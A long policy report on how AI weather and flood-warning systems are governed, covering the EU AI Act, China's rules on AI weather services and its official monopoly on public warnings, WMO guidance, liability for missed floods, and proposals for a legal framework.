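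The exemption does cover a similar tool that interprets flood or wildfire risk before a likely emergency to help a commander decide where to position crews. The Commission regards this as preparation because human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. A map that colours five valleys by flood risk would therefore probably be exempt, but a program that generated the instruction "send two boats to the third valley" probably would not.

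The public flood-warning model is outside the list of high-risk uses. None of the eight areas includes weather or flood forecasting as such. Under the Commission's draft guidance on emergency services, systems that identify flood-prone regions, model the spread of wildfires or monitor the weather are not high-risk unless their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The draft has no example of a model that triggers public warnings, but the same reasoning applies because a phone alert telling residents to leave doesn't dispatch anyone.

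A flood-warning model that warns a whole town to evacuate is not high-risk. This is odd under the amended definition, because the model's purpose is to reduce risks to people's health and safety, which the Act calls a safety function. But a safety function matters only if the model is part of a regulated product or listed infrastructure. The Commission therefore counts a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk when a critical entity uses it, along with one that links water levels to the control of locks to protect roads.

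A flood model could still become high-risk if a provider built it into dispatch software, because the Commission would assess the linked components as one system. The draft also suggests that emergency services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so a model used to direct their buses could be high-risk too.

Article 50, one of the Act's lighter rules, also affects warnings. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An AI-written flood warning would normally qualify for this exception if a duty officer checks it before the agency issues it.

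The carbon-accounting tool, which estimates a company's emissions from fuel bills and supplier data, does not pass the first step because no listed use covers it. Its errors could still mislead investors or hide a broken climate promise. The tool could pass this step if a public authority adapted it to decide which households qualify for help with heating costs, because the list includes systems that judge people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

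### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities.

A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city fire service that installed dispatch software in 2026 could therefore use it for four years before the high-risk duties applied, and a private grid company could keep using an old anomaly detector indefinitely without meeting them, provided its design didn't change significantly.

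The exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a provider sells one copy before December 2027, it can go on selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the duties. This gives the provider a reason to avoid changing the design, which is a problem for systems that depend on the weather, because the climate is changing. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on recent data as a significant change.

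### Is the scope too narrow?

Critics have argued since the Act was first proposed that it overlooks the climate. Climate Change AI, a group that promotes the use of machine learning against climate change, published one such critique in 2021. *CCAI's comments on the EU's proposed Harmonized Rules on AI* suggested that effects on climate mitigation and adaptation should help determine whether a system is high-risk. It also suggested that providers of high-risk systems should report emissions from both the computing and the system's use. A company selling AI to find oil, for example, would have to estimate the emissions from the extra oil.

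The final Act adopted little of this. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, but it does not classify a system as high-risk because of its effect on emissions. The first suggestion would also have suited the Act poorly, because logs, accurate output and a stop button help when a system makes mistakes, but oil-finding software does the most damage to the climate when it works well. Reporting would address that problem better, although indirect effects would be hard to estimate and providers would have some freedom to choose favourable assumptions.

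A second criticism is that the definition of a safety component is too narrow. The Florence School reports that researchers and companies often hold this view because the definition may leave out uses such as managing electricity demand. Its article does not take account of the July amendment. The concern is reasonable for software that can change the charging of thousands of cars at once, since a fault could disturb the grid even if the software was only meant to save money. The amended wording could cover such a system if its failure would endanger people, but the Commission's draft makes coverage less likely.

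The case for a short list is that most AI tools do little harm when they fail, and paperwork takes time from people who could be improving them. A demand forecast that is 2% too high usually just costs some money. If every such tool needed a risk file, a conformity assessment and trained supervisors, small companies might keep using a worse method that needed none of them. Adding flood forecasting to the list could also distort weather services' choice of models. A physics-based model that follows equations written by people probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so a weather service would face new duties for adopting an AI model but none for keeping an older physics-based model that missed more floods.

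That argument works well for the carbon-accounting tool and most demand forecasts. It is much weaker for public flood warnings, where a missed flood could kill as many people as a badly dispatched rescue crew. National weather services have experience testing models and answer to governments, which may justify giving them lighter duties. But the list also omits private companies' flood models, regardless of how well those companies test them.

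The EU could close this gap without a new law. The Commission can add uses within the eight existing areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed, and flood warnings might fit under essential public services. In the meantime, a weather service that buys a flood model can write the high-risk requirements into the contract, as the Commission suggests for grid companies.

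## China's rules for AI weather services and the single official warning

The EU's AI Act leaves weather forecasting off its list of high-risk uses, but China has a regulation specifically for AI weather services. An older Chinese law affects public warnings more, because it allows only official weather stations to issue them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) supports a milder form of the same principle. A single official warning makes clear who is responsible, but it can keep a better forecast from the public.

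### The Measures for AI weather services

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA), which runs the national weather service, and the country's internet regulator issued the Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services on 23 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 June. The CMA's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* describes them as the first legal standard of this kind among members of the World Meteorological Organization. The Measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below a national law, and apply on land and in waters under Chinese jurisdiction, according to MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025).

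Part of the Measures promotes AI by requiring CMA to build a database for AI work in meteorology and to encourage researchers and companies to cooperate (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45 on Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Service*).

Suppose a company wants to sell AI wind forecasts to ports. Its main duties appear in slides by a CMA official, Pan (2025), in *AI + Meteorology*, and in an article by Liu, in *Measures for AI meteorological application services of China promulgated*:

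- The company must register with the weather authority of its province.
- It must get its weather data legally, with labels that give the source and any limits on use.
- It must file its algorithm with the authorities and complete a security assessment where national rules require one.
- It must label products that AI generates.
- It must protect its data and systems, review information before releasing it, and give people a way to complain.
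- If it passes on public forecasts or severe-weather warnings, they must come from official stations.

According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a general rule on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025 and reinforces the labelling duty. China Daily reports that online platforms must check files for hidden labels and add visible ones.

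These duties concern who provides a service and where its data come from more than how accurate its forecasts are. Neither Pan nor Liu mentions a minimum hit rate or a trial on live weather, and Pan lists a quality inspection system as still to be built. On their accounts, the port company could meet every duty with a model that regularly underestimated wind speeds. Liu also doesn't say whether a person must carry out the review before release, so the review may not put a human in the loop.

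Pan's slides describe stricter treatment for high-risk uses, such as disaster forecasting, and lighter treatment for low-risk ones, such as tourism weather apps. Liu and MLex mention only the general principle of graded supervision, so the two examples seem to be an official's explanation of how CMA means to apply the Measures rather than a legal list like the EU's. Pan doesn't say what extra duties a disaster forecaster would have.

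None of these accounts describes a fine for breaking the Measures. The fines that officials have threatened come from older legislation.

### Article 22 and the private forecaster

China's legislature adopted the Meteorological Law in 1999, long before today's AI weather models. 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国气象法（2016年修订）* (2016) is the text as of its third amendment. Article 22 requires official stations to issue public forecasts and severe-weather warnings, and to correct them as the weather changes. No other organisation or individual may issue either to the public. Under Article 38, the authorities can order an offender to stop, give a formal warning and impose a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about 7,000 US dollars).

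Hangzhou Net's *警示！传播气象信息，切勿任性而为！* (2026) lists three offences that carry the same maximum fine under separate regulations on weather disasters. The first two are issuing a disaster warning without authority and spreading false information about dangerous weather. The third applies to broadcasters, newspapers and telecoms companies that fail to carry an official warning as required.

Article 22 was easier to enforce when a forecast needed a supercomputer. In July 2026, as Typhoon Bavi approached eastern China, bloggers used open AI models to post their own forecasts of its track and rainfall. Some sold predictions for particular places at about 10 yuan each (state broadcaster 中国之声, *网络博主发布AI台风预报，涉嫌违法*, 2026). One blogger gave a "90 per cent chance" that the storm could move deep into Shandong province (Peng, *Typhoon Bavi nears Chinese bloggers warned amateur AI forecasts may be illegal*,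 2026). Others put "personal opinion, for reference only" in a corner of the video (Yicai, *博主自行发布台风预测还收费？专家：涉嫌违法*, 2026).

Li Lei, who teaches at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, told the broadcaster that the law allows bloggers to analyse data and research papers but not to issue forecasts. Huang Xiang, of Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, also spoke to the broadcaster and distinguished a forecast for the general public from a weather service for an individual client. In Huang's view, bloggers who combine several models' data and predict the weather in public are forecasting, even if they call it "academic research".

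The table applies their readings, together with CMA's advice to companies that reuse official forecasts.

| What a private forecaster does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Passes on an official warning, naming the station and time of issue | Yes |
| Explains how typhoons form, or analyses past storms | Yes |
| Registers, then sells a wind farm its own forecast | Probably |
| Sells a forecast for one town to anyone who pays | Unclear |
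| Posts its own track forecast for an approaching typhoon | No |
| Texts residents its own rainstorm alert | No |

The case in the fourth row is unclear because each buyer is an individual client, but a seller who takes orders from anybody is close to serving the general public. Neither accuracy nor a label saying it was AI-generated would make a forecast legal to publish, since Article 22 is about who issues it.

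Article 22 makes a public body responsible for every warning, but it doesn't guarantee human control, because an official station could automate its warnings without breaking the rule. In July 2026, CMA released its own AI system, Fenghe, a language model that answers the public's weather questions and gives personalised risk warnings. People's Daily (2026) reported in *人工智能气象服务系统“风和”大语言模型发布* that Fenghe had completed the official filing for generative AI.

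### Enforcement since 2025

The clearest AI case became public on 20 July 2026. *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* (王, 2026) reports that a public-service platform texted residents about an extreme rainstorm. Its software had collected scraps of information from the internet, written the alert and sent it without anyone checking with the local weather office. The alert differed greatly from the official forecast. After a member of the public complained, weather officials summoned the platform's manager, ordered the platform to stop and delete the alert, and demanded a timetable for fixing the problem.

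王 reports no fine and cites Articles 22 and 38 of the Law, not the Measures. Yet the Measures require a review before release, which should have caught this alert.

A second case, in Hangzhou, led to a penalty, but the reports don't mention AI. A technology company had spliced together old footage of a tornado, floods and a swamped garage under the title "Attention, everyone in Hangzhou". The video drew more than 24,000 views within hours. Some viewers began storing water, and others asked whether they needed to evacuate. Weather records showed no tornado or heavy rain in the city at the time. Hangzhou Daily (2026), in *杭州开出首张虚假气象信息案罚单*, reported that the city made the company delete the video and penalised it, but did not say how large the penalty was.

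The video was false, so the city could have punished the company even without an official monopoly on forecasts. The Bavi bloggers are a better test of Article 22, because they may have believed their forecasts and some may have been right. State media warned that the bloggers were probably breaking the law. The July reports don't mention fines against any of them or compare their forecasts with what the typhoon did.

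Hangzhou's case also suggests that enforcement depends on having enough staff in the right place. Weather officials had been slow to find and deal with offenders, so the city moved 31 kinds of weather-related penalties to its general enforcement agency. The Hangzhou case was that agency's first of this kind.

CMA has also tried persuasion. When rumours of typhoon-strength winds and tornadoes spread in northern China in spring 2025, it had a chief forecaster answer them on social media and private weather accounts follow up with explanations that supported the official message, according to Legal Daily's *中国气象局创新普法模式推动气象高质量发展* (2026).

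These cases are weak evidence about the Measures' effect. To judge it, researchers would need to count false alerts before and after June 2025 and find out how many companies improved or abandoned a service because of the new duties.

### WMO's version and what is binding

In June 2025, WMO's Executive Council agreed on an AI action plan that keeps national weather services as the "single authoritative voice" on warnings (WMO, 2025). According to WMO's *EC-79 Resolutions and Recommendations*, the council also set up a Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and adopted guidance on how outside sources, including AI, can contribute to WMO's network of forecasting centres.

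The World Meteorological Congress, in which all members can vote, went further in October and agreed to write a new strategy for the network that includes AI. It invited companies and universities to help develop the technology. It also approved new technical regulations on early warning services, partly to get countries to support the authoritative role of their weather services in national law, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). Congress wants AI to complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them, and recognised that AI still has considerable difficulty with severe local weather.

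The technical regulations have the most legal weight of these decisions. WMO's founding convention obliges members to do their utmost to carry out Congress's decisions, and to explain why to the Secretary-General if they find a technical requirement impracticable. But WMO can't fine a government that doesn't comply. The invitation to companies is only a statement, and WMO sent members a draft of it for comment in July 2025. The council's guidance and advisory group steer WMO's own work.

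None of this directly binds a private forecaster. A blogger in another country who posts a typhoon forecast breaks the law only if that country has a rule like Article 22. WMO's announcements don't call for such a ban. A weather service can be authoritative, meaning that everyone knows its warnings are the official ones, without being the only one allowed to publish forecasts.

### One voice or several

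The main argument for a single official warning is that people who receive conflicting messages may wait to see who is right. An invented example shows how much this delay matters. Suppose the official service warns of 60 out of 100 floods, a private model warns of 80, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Private model warns | Private model is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Official service warns | 48 floods | 12 floods |
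| Official service is silent | 32 floods | 8 floods |

If both the official service and the AI service can warn the public, people get at least one warning for 92 floods instead of 60. But for 44 of those 92 floods, only one service warns them. If everyone waits when the services disagree, people act before only 48 floods, fewer than if they had heard from the official service alone. In this example, letting both services publish warnings does more good than the official monopoly only if more than about 27% of people act on a warning from just one service.

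The result changes if people always follow an official warning, whatever the private model shows. They then act before at least 60 floods, and the private model can only increase that number. This favours WMO's milder version, as long as people can tell which warning is official. The example leaves out false alarms, which would be more common with two sources. It also overstates how often the two sources would disagree, because forecasters share much of the same data and so make some of the same mistakes.

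The best result comes from putting the better model inside the official service, which would give people 80 warnings from a single source. Two competing sources would do better only if about 73% of people acted on a warning issued by only one of them.

Official services sometimes adopt outside work. Pan reports that CMA's AI models draw on research at two universities and Huawei. According to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026), CMA launched a second competition in April 2026 to bring AI models into daily use. The US National Hurricane Center also uses DeepMind's model.

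There is no sign that the official monopoly on warnings kept a better forecast of Typhoon Bavi from the public. A model that combines AI with physics-based forecasting predicted landfall near Yuhuan, in Zhejiang province, 108 hours ahead, according to Niu Zeyi, one of its developers, quoted in *巧用AI“追风测雨* (张, 2026). This is a single storm that the official service got right, so it is a weaker test of the monopoly than a storm the service got wrong.

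Defenders of the monopoly also point to the poor quality of amateur forecasts. The 金台资讯 commentary *博主发AI台风预报，违法* (2026) argues that if official forecasters with professional equipment can't always be right, a blogger's rough estimate is even less reliable. Guo Shan, who helped develop the Fuxi weather model, told 中国之声 that such models are too coarse for local forecasts and describe extremes poorly. An official service that uses the same models has the same problem, but it also has rain gauges, other models and staff who know the area. This is a good reason to distrust a lone blogger, but weak grounds for silencing a company with a better record than the official service.

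CMA also has a conflict of interest. It supervises private AI weather services, offers its own AI to the public and runs the only stations that may issue a public forecast. If a rival's model were better, CMA itself would have to admit it. Outsiders can't easily show the public that an official forecast is going wrong if they aren't allowed to publish their own forecasts until the storm is over.

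New rules in the city of Chongqing, in force since 1 December 2026, could add to this problem. Officials presented them partly as a response to social media accounts that interpret weather information carelessly to attract attention, according to 华龙网's *《重庆市气象信息服务办法》12月1日起施行* (2026). If officials define "carelessly" too broadly, a meteorologist might hesitate to say that an official forecast looks too low.

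More usefully, the same rules require schools, hospitals, stations and shopping centres to pass on official warnings, and remote villages are to get them by loudspeaker, gong, whistle or a knock on the door. These duties matter because a single warning protects people only if it reaches them, and a legal monopoly does not ensure that by itself. The rules also encourage private companies to provide specialised forecasts for industries such as farming and energy.

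The principle of a single official warning works least well where the official service is weak. Congress acknowledged large differences in forecasting ability between countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that disaster deaths are at least six times lower in countries with good warning systems. Those countries also tend to have sturdier houses and better hospitals. If a service short of power, like Malawi's during Cyclone Jude, were the only body allowed to warn the public, a private forecaster or neighbouring country that saw the danger would have to persuade that service to issue the warning. A law that reserves warnings to one body therefore needs to name a substitute for when that body can't issue them.

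## Who answers when a mistake does harm

Suppose a weather service in an EU country is the only body allowed to warn the public about floods, and it buys an AI flood model from a private company in January 2027. One night the model gives a 2% chance of flooding in a valley. The forecaster on duty issues no warning, the river floods, and a woman drowns in her flat. Her family could try to claim against the company, the weather service, the forecaster or the state. They probably have the best chance against the company, because a new EU law can make a software producer pay even if it was not careless.

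### The company that supplied the model

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, and counts a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is "no-fault", so even a careful manufacturer must pay for the harm a defect causes.

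According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a recent correction moved forward by one day. An older model stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially. Each country must also pass its own law to put the Directive into effect. Germany's law starts on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith could find no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

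The company might argue that it sold information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That argument would fail if the weather service runs the model on its own computers, because the model is clearly software. It is stronger if the company runs the model itself and sends the service a forecast every six hours. Courts have not yet decided how to distinguish software from information in such cases.

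The Directive exempts free, open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A weather service that builds its own system from an exempt model might then count as the manufacturer. The Directive defines manufacturers to include anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its preamble counts products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. Nobody has tested this reading on a weather service.

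### What the family has to prove

The family must prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If its purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider its failure to do so, and the European Parliament and Council give a smoke alarm as an example. A working smoke alarm should go off in almost every fire, but every flood model misses some floods, so one miss proves little. The family would have a better case if the model kept missing the same kind of flood. Showing that a rival model predicted this flood would not be enough, because a better product on the market does not by itself make the others defective.

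The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for a model that underestimates extremes, since published experiments show that AI models can fail in this way. Finland doesn't allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

It is harder to prove that the defect caused the death. Suppose a correct forecast had a 90% chance of leading to a warning, the warning had an 80% chance of reaching the woman, and she then had a 65% chance of leaving in time. The chance that a correct forecast would have saved her is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.65, or about 47%. Although each step was likely, the family would narrowly lose if they had to show that the defect more likely than not caused her death. Courts rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the company's lawyers could dispute each step.

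The Directive makes some of this easier. Once the family has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. That might help them with questions about how the model works, but not with whether the woman would have woken up and left, since that is not a technical question.

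A court must also presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as a legal duty to keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and its list of those systems does not include public flood-warning models. This gap also weakens the family's position under the Directive.

### Losses outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

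| Loss in the flood | Covered if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A family's home and furniture | Yes |
| A van used for both work and family trips | Yes |
| A shop's stock | No |
| Wages lost only because the workplace closed | No |
| A grid company's transformer | No |

The last row matters for AI in power grids. If a faulty switching program burned out a transformer, the grid company could not claim under the Directive, because the company is not an individual and the transformer is purely professional property. The Florence School of Regulation notes that claims for damage to the network depend on national liability laws, which vary by country. A patient injured in the resulting power cut could still claim under the Directive, but would have to link the injury to the defect.

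The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's carelessness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the carelessness caused the harm. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

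National courts therefore have to apply their existing rules on fault. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* is fairly optimistic that those rules can adapt, but notes that when an opaque system causes harm, it is often unclear whether anyone was at fault. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

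### The weather service and the government

Whether the family can sue a European weather service for negligence also depends on national law. In the United States they would probably get nothing from the government, because people can sue the federal government for negligence but not over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgment and policy.

In November 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after a forecast of good weather. A storm caught them the next day and four crew members died. A nearby weather buoy had been sending erratic wind readings, and the government had neither fixed nor replaced it. A trial judge found this negligent and awarded damages, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Aldrich (1986), in *Brown v. United States of America*, reasoned that the government may decide how much to spend on buoys, computers and staff. The Supreme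 Court had once held the government responsible for a lighthouse that went dark, because sailors relied on a light that was supposed to be working. Aldrich thought the buoy case was different because nobody had told the fishermen that its wind data were in use. A decision to rely on an AI model, or not to pay for a second one, looks much like the decision about the buoy.

Flood claims face further obstacles. After the Kansas River flooded Kansas City in 1951, businesses sued, saying officials had assured them that the river would not overflow. In *National Mfg. Co. v. United States*, Woodrough (1954) rejected the claims on several grounds, including a 1928 law, since narrowed by the Supreme Court, that freed the government from liability for flood damage. Woodrough also held that the forecasters were immune. A lower court, the Western District of Missouri, had remarked in *Western Mercantile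 Co. v. United States* (1953) that no one in the area could accurately forecast floods. That excuse is weaker now, but the forecasters' immunity does not depend on it.

The immunity may not cover a failure to follow a fixed rule. After a plane crash killed two pilots in 2003, the plane's owner and insurer blamed turbulence that the National Weather Service had not forecast. The service's instructions said that an advisory "will be issued" when severe turbulence occurs or is expected. Kagan, West and colleagues, in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, report the view of the government and the lower courts that forecasters could judge whether there would be severe turbulence, but had to issue the advisory once they decided there would be. The claim failed because no forecaster had decided that there would be severe turbulence.

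AI could make this distinction more important. Suppose an agency's rules require a warning whenever the model gives at least a 15% chance of flooding. If the model gave 20% and the agency issued no warning, it could hardly claim to have used its discretion. In the family's case the model gave 2%, so the same rule would protect the agency. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its thresholds vague, even though a clear threshold, publicly set in advance, is one of the better forms of human control.

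### The forecaster and the "moral crumple zone"

The forecaster is the easiest person to blame because they saw the 2% figure and did nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

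Whether the forecaster deserves blame depends on what they could have done. They deserve serious blame if they ignored a radar screen full of heavy rain, but not if they had no time to check and no source of information except the model.

The Directive offers some protection against misplaced blame. The company can't reduce what it owes the family by arguing that the forecaster should have caught the error, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the weather service afterwards. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a product, including lapses of concentration by machine operators. Automation bias is at least as predictable, so a model that is safe only if a tired forecaster checks every output perfectly could be defective.

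The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have made the problem worse. Wilson and colleagues point out that it excluded systems in which a person played a role, which would have given companies a reason to add a person in name only.

### The L'Aquila trial

Prosecutors in Italy went beyond a claim for damages and brought criminal charges over an assessment of earthquake risk. Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila for months when a commission of experts met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to six years in prison for manslaughter.

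Prosecutors argued that reassuring statements by De Bernardinis had persuaded people to sleep indoors, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. The prosecutors did not need to show that the experts should have predicted the earthquake. De Bernardinis had told a journalist that the tremors were releasing energy and so reducing the risk, an idea most earthquake scientists reject. Motherboard reports that the idea had come up during the experts' discussions and that they failed to object.

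An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. It cleared De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but upheld his conviction over 13 others (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*) and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

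Lucy Jones, an adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the split outcome seemed appropriate, because the scientists had supplied an analysis while De Bernardinis had played down the risk in public. The prosecutor complained that the outcome put all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection agency. Both views have some merit, since De Bernardinis chose to make the statement but was repeating an idea that the experts had not challenged.

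The case suggests that a flood service takes a greater legal risk by telling people they are safe than by missing a flood. That distinction is reasonable because a false assurance can stop people from taking their own precautions. But the scientists spent about five years under investigation or on trial before they were cleared. International bodies warned that such cases could deter scientists from advising governments, according to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*.

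### Logs, incident reports and investigations

Lawyers and investigators need to know what the model showed that night. A useful log would include the model's version, its input data, every forecast, what the forecaster had on screen, and any override and the reason for it. Without this log, nobody could tell whether the model failed, its rainfall data arrived late, or the forecaster misread the result.

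The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a water company's AI system let sewage into a river, the provider might have to report it even if nobody fell ill. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

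The word "irreversible" could exclude many failures. Spain restored power 16 hours after the 2025 blackout, so a company might argue that a similar failure caused by AI was reversible, although any deaths would still count. The family's case has a more basic problem, because the duty does not apply to a flood model that isn't high-risk. Another EU law has required reports about the security of digital products since 11 September 2026 (European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026)), but a model that only underestimates rain has no security flaw to report.

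Aviation has a better system for learning from mistakes. Under the international rules on air accidents, investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents, and leave blame and liability to others. In the United States, pilots and controllers can also report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. These reports include near misses, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. If a forecaster caught a model's error in time to warn a town, nobody would have to report it under the Act, even though the same fault might kill people elsewhere a month later.

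An independent flood investigator would need access to the model as well as the logs, so that it could rerun the forecast with corrected data. It should also have no stake in the result. The association of European grid companies published the expert report on the Iberian blackout, even though the report covered the conduct of some of the association's own members.

### Whether lawsuits would lead to better warnings

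Liability for only one kind of mistake can distort warnings. Suppose a service had to pay 10 million dollars for each missed flood but nothing for a needless evacuation. It would save money by warning even at a 1% chance of flooding, when 99 out of 100 evacuations would be unnecessary. If it had to pay only for needless evacuations, it would save the most money by never warning anyone. A service that pays only for carelessness has less reason to warn too often or too rarely, as long as courts accept that a careful forecaster will sometimes be wrong.

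Aldrich doubted that they would. Weather forecasts fail so often that, if even a few claimants found an expert to persuade a judge, the cost to the government could be "unlimited and intolerable". Aldrich also criticised a ruling that had held the Coast Guard liable for marking a hazard with too few buoys. After such a ruling, an official who could afford only one buoy might place none. Similarly, a weather service might stop publishing forecasts for rivers where it has little data.

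Immunity leaves victims without compensation, and it can also leave the public unaware of known problems with forecasts. The fishermen's families argued that the government should at least have told sailors it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. Aldrich held that this was also a matter for the government, and thought its policy of not announcing such changes was reasonable. By the same reasoning, a service that knew its AI model did badly in atmospheric rivers would have no legal duty to tell the public.

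These are arguments about incentives, and neither the American cases nor L'Aquila provides data on how liability affects warnings. American forecasts have improved greatly despite decades of immunity, so lawsuits were evidently not necessary for progress, though they might have brought it sooner. The case for holding companies liable is stronger, because they profit from sales and decide how much to spend on testing. A public forecaster gains nothing from failing to predict a flood and already has strong reasons to get the forecast right.

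Candour needs separate protection, because a forecaster who expects a confidential report to end up in court will write as little as possible. But a family with no access to evidence can't prove its case. American aviation law deals with this by keeping the safety board's conclusions out of damages suits while letting courts use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for floods could give the court the automatic log and only the investigators the forecaster's own account.

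The family might still lose, perhaps because of that 47%. Under the Directive, countries may set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people when nobody can be held liable for a defective product. A scheme for flood victims that did not depend on a defect would go further, and could pay the family without requiring them to show who or what had failed.

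## What a legal framework would need to contain

Compensation is paid only after a flood, so the law also needs rules that make missed warnings less likely. International bodies have made many proposals for climate AI, but hardly any would be binding. Most concern promoting AI or limiting its energy use, not who can overrule it. A framework for a flood-warning service would need about eleven clauses, most of which could be added to a country's existing weather law.

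### Proposals made so far

The most detailed roadmap, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), came from the Global Partnership on AI, a forum where governments and experts discuss the technology. It makes 48 recommendations to governments. Some would help a flood service, such as those for certification, shared standards for evaluating AI, and public money to create trusted auditors. None would require a fallback or let an operator overrule a system. The recommendations are its authors' personal opinions, not the policy of the partnership's members.

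*A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), an article on the OECD's AI website, summarises the roadmap and adds that evaluation must be continuous. *We need to use AI to fight climate change*, a guest post on the same site that does not give the OECD's official view, favours "soft law" such as certification programmes and standards. Certification protects the public only if somebody requires it, because a provider with a poor model can otherwise choose not to apply.

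The UN climate convention's Technology Executive Committee recommended regulatory frameworks to make AI transparent, fair and accountable in a 2025 draft paper. It launched the final version that July, according to UN Climate Change's *AI and Climate Action* (2025). Regulation was also among the themes of a forum the committee held in Tanzania in October, according to UNFCCC slides. The committee advises governments but can't make rules for them.

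The COP31 climate summit in November 2026 went no further. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries failed to agree on an overarching pact. They did adopt seven decisions on technology. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) describes the choice of a host for the Climate Technology Centre as the most significant of these.

Turkey's voluntary AI pledge drew 271 commitments at its launch, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026). But its text, the COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, says its objectives "create no new obligations" and mentions early warning only as a use that signatories might help to fund. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, expects yearly progress checks until 2030 to ensure accountability. World Resources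 Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) argues that the pledge lacks accountability mechanisms, though most of its criticisms concern data centres.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that it ended with a call for an inclusive global system of governance. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), there was little common ground on rules, and wider access to the technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. The next session is in May 2027.

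WMO held two 90-minute online consultations with developing countries' weather services before the Dialogue. The agenda in Saulo's (2026) *Invitation to participate in the WMO Consultation on Advancing Equitable Access* included the changing roles of public services and private companies.

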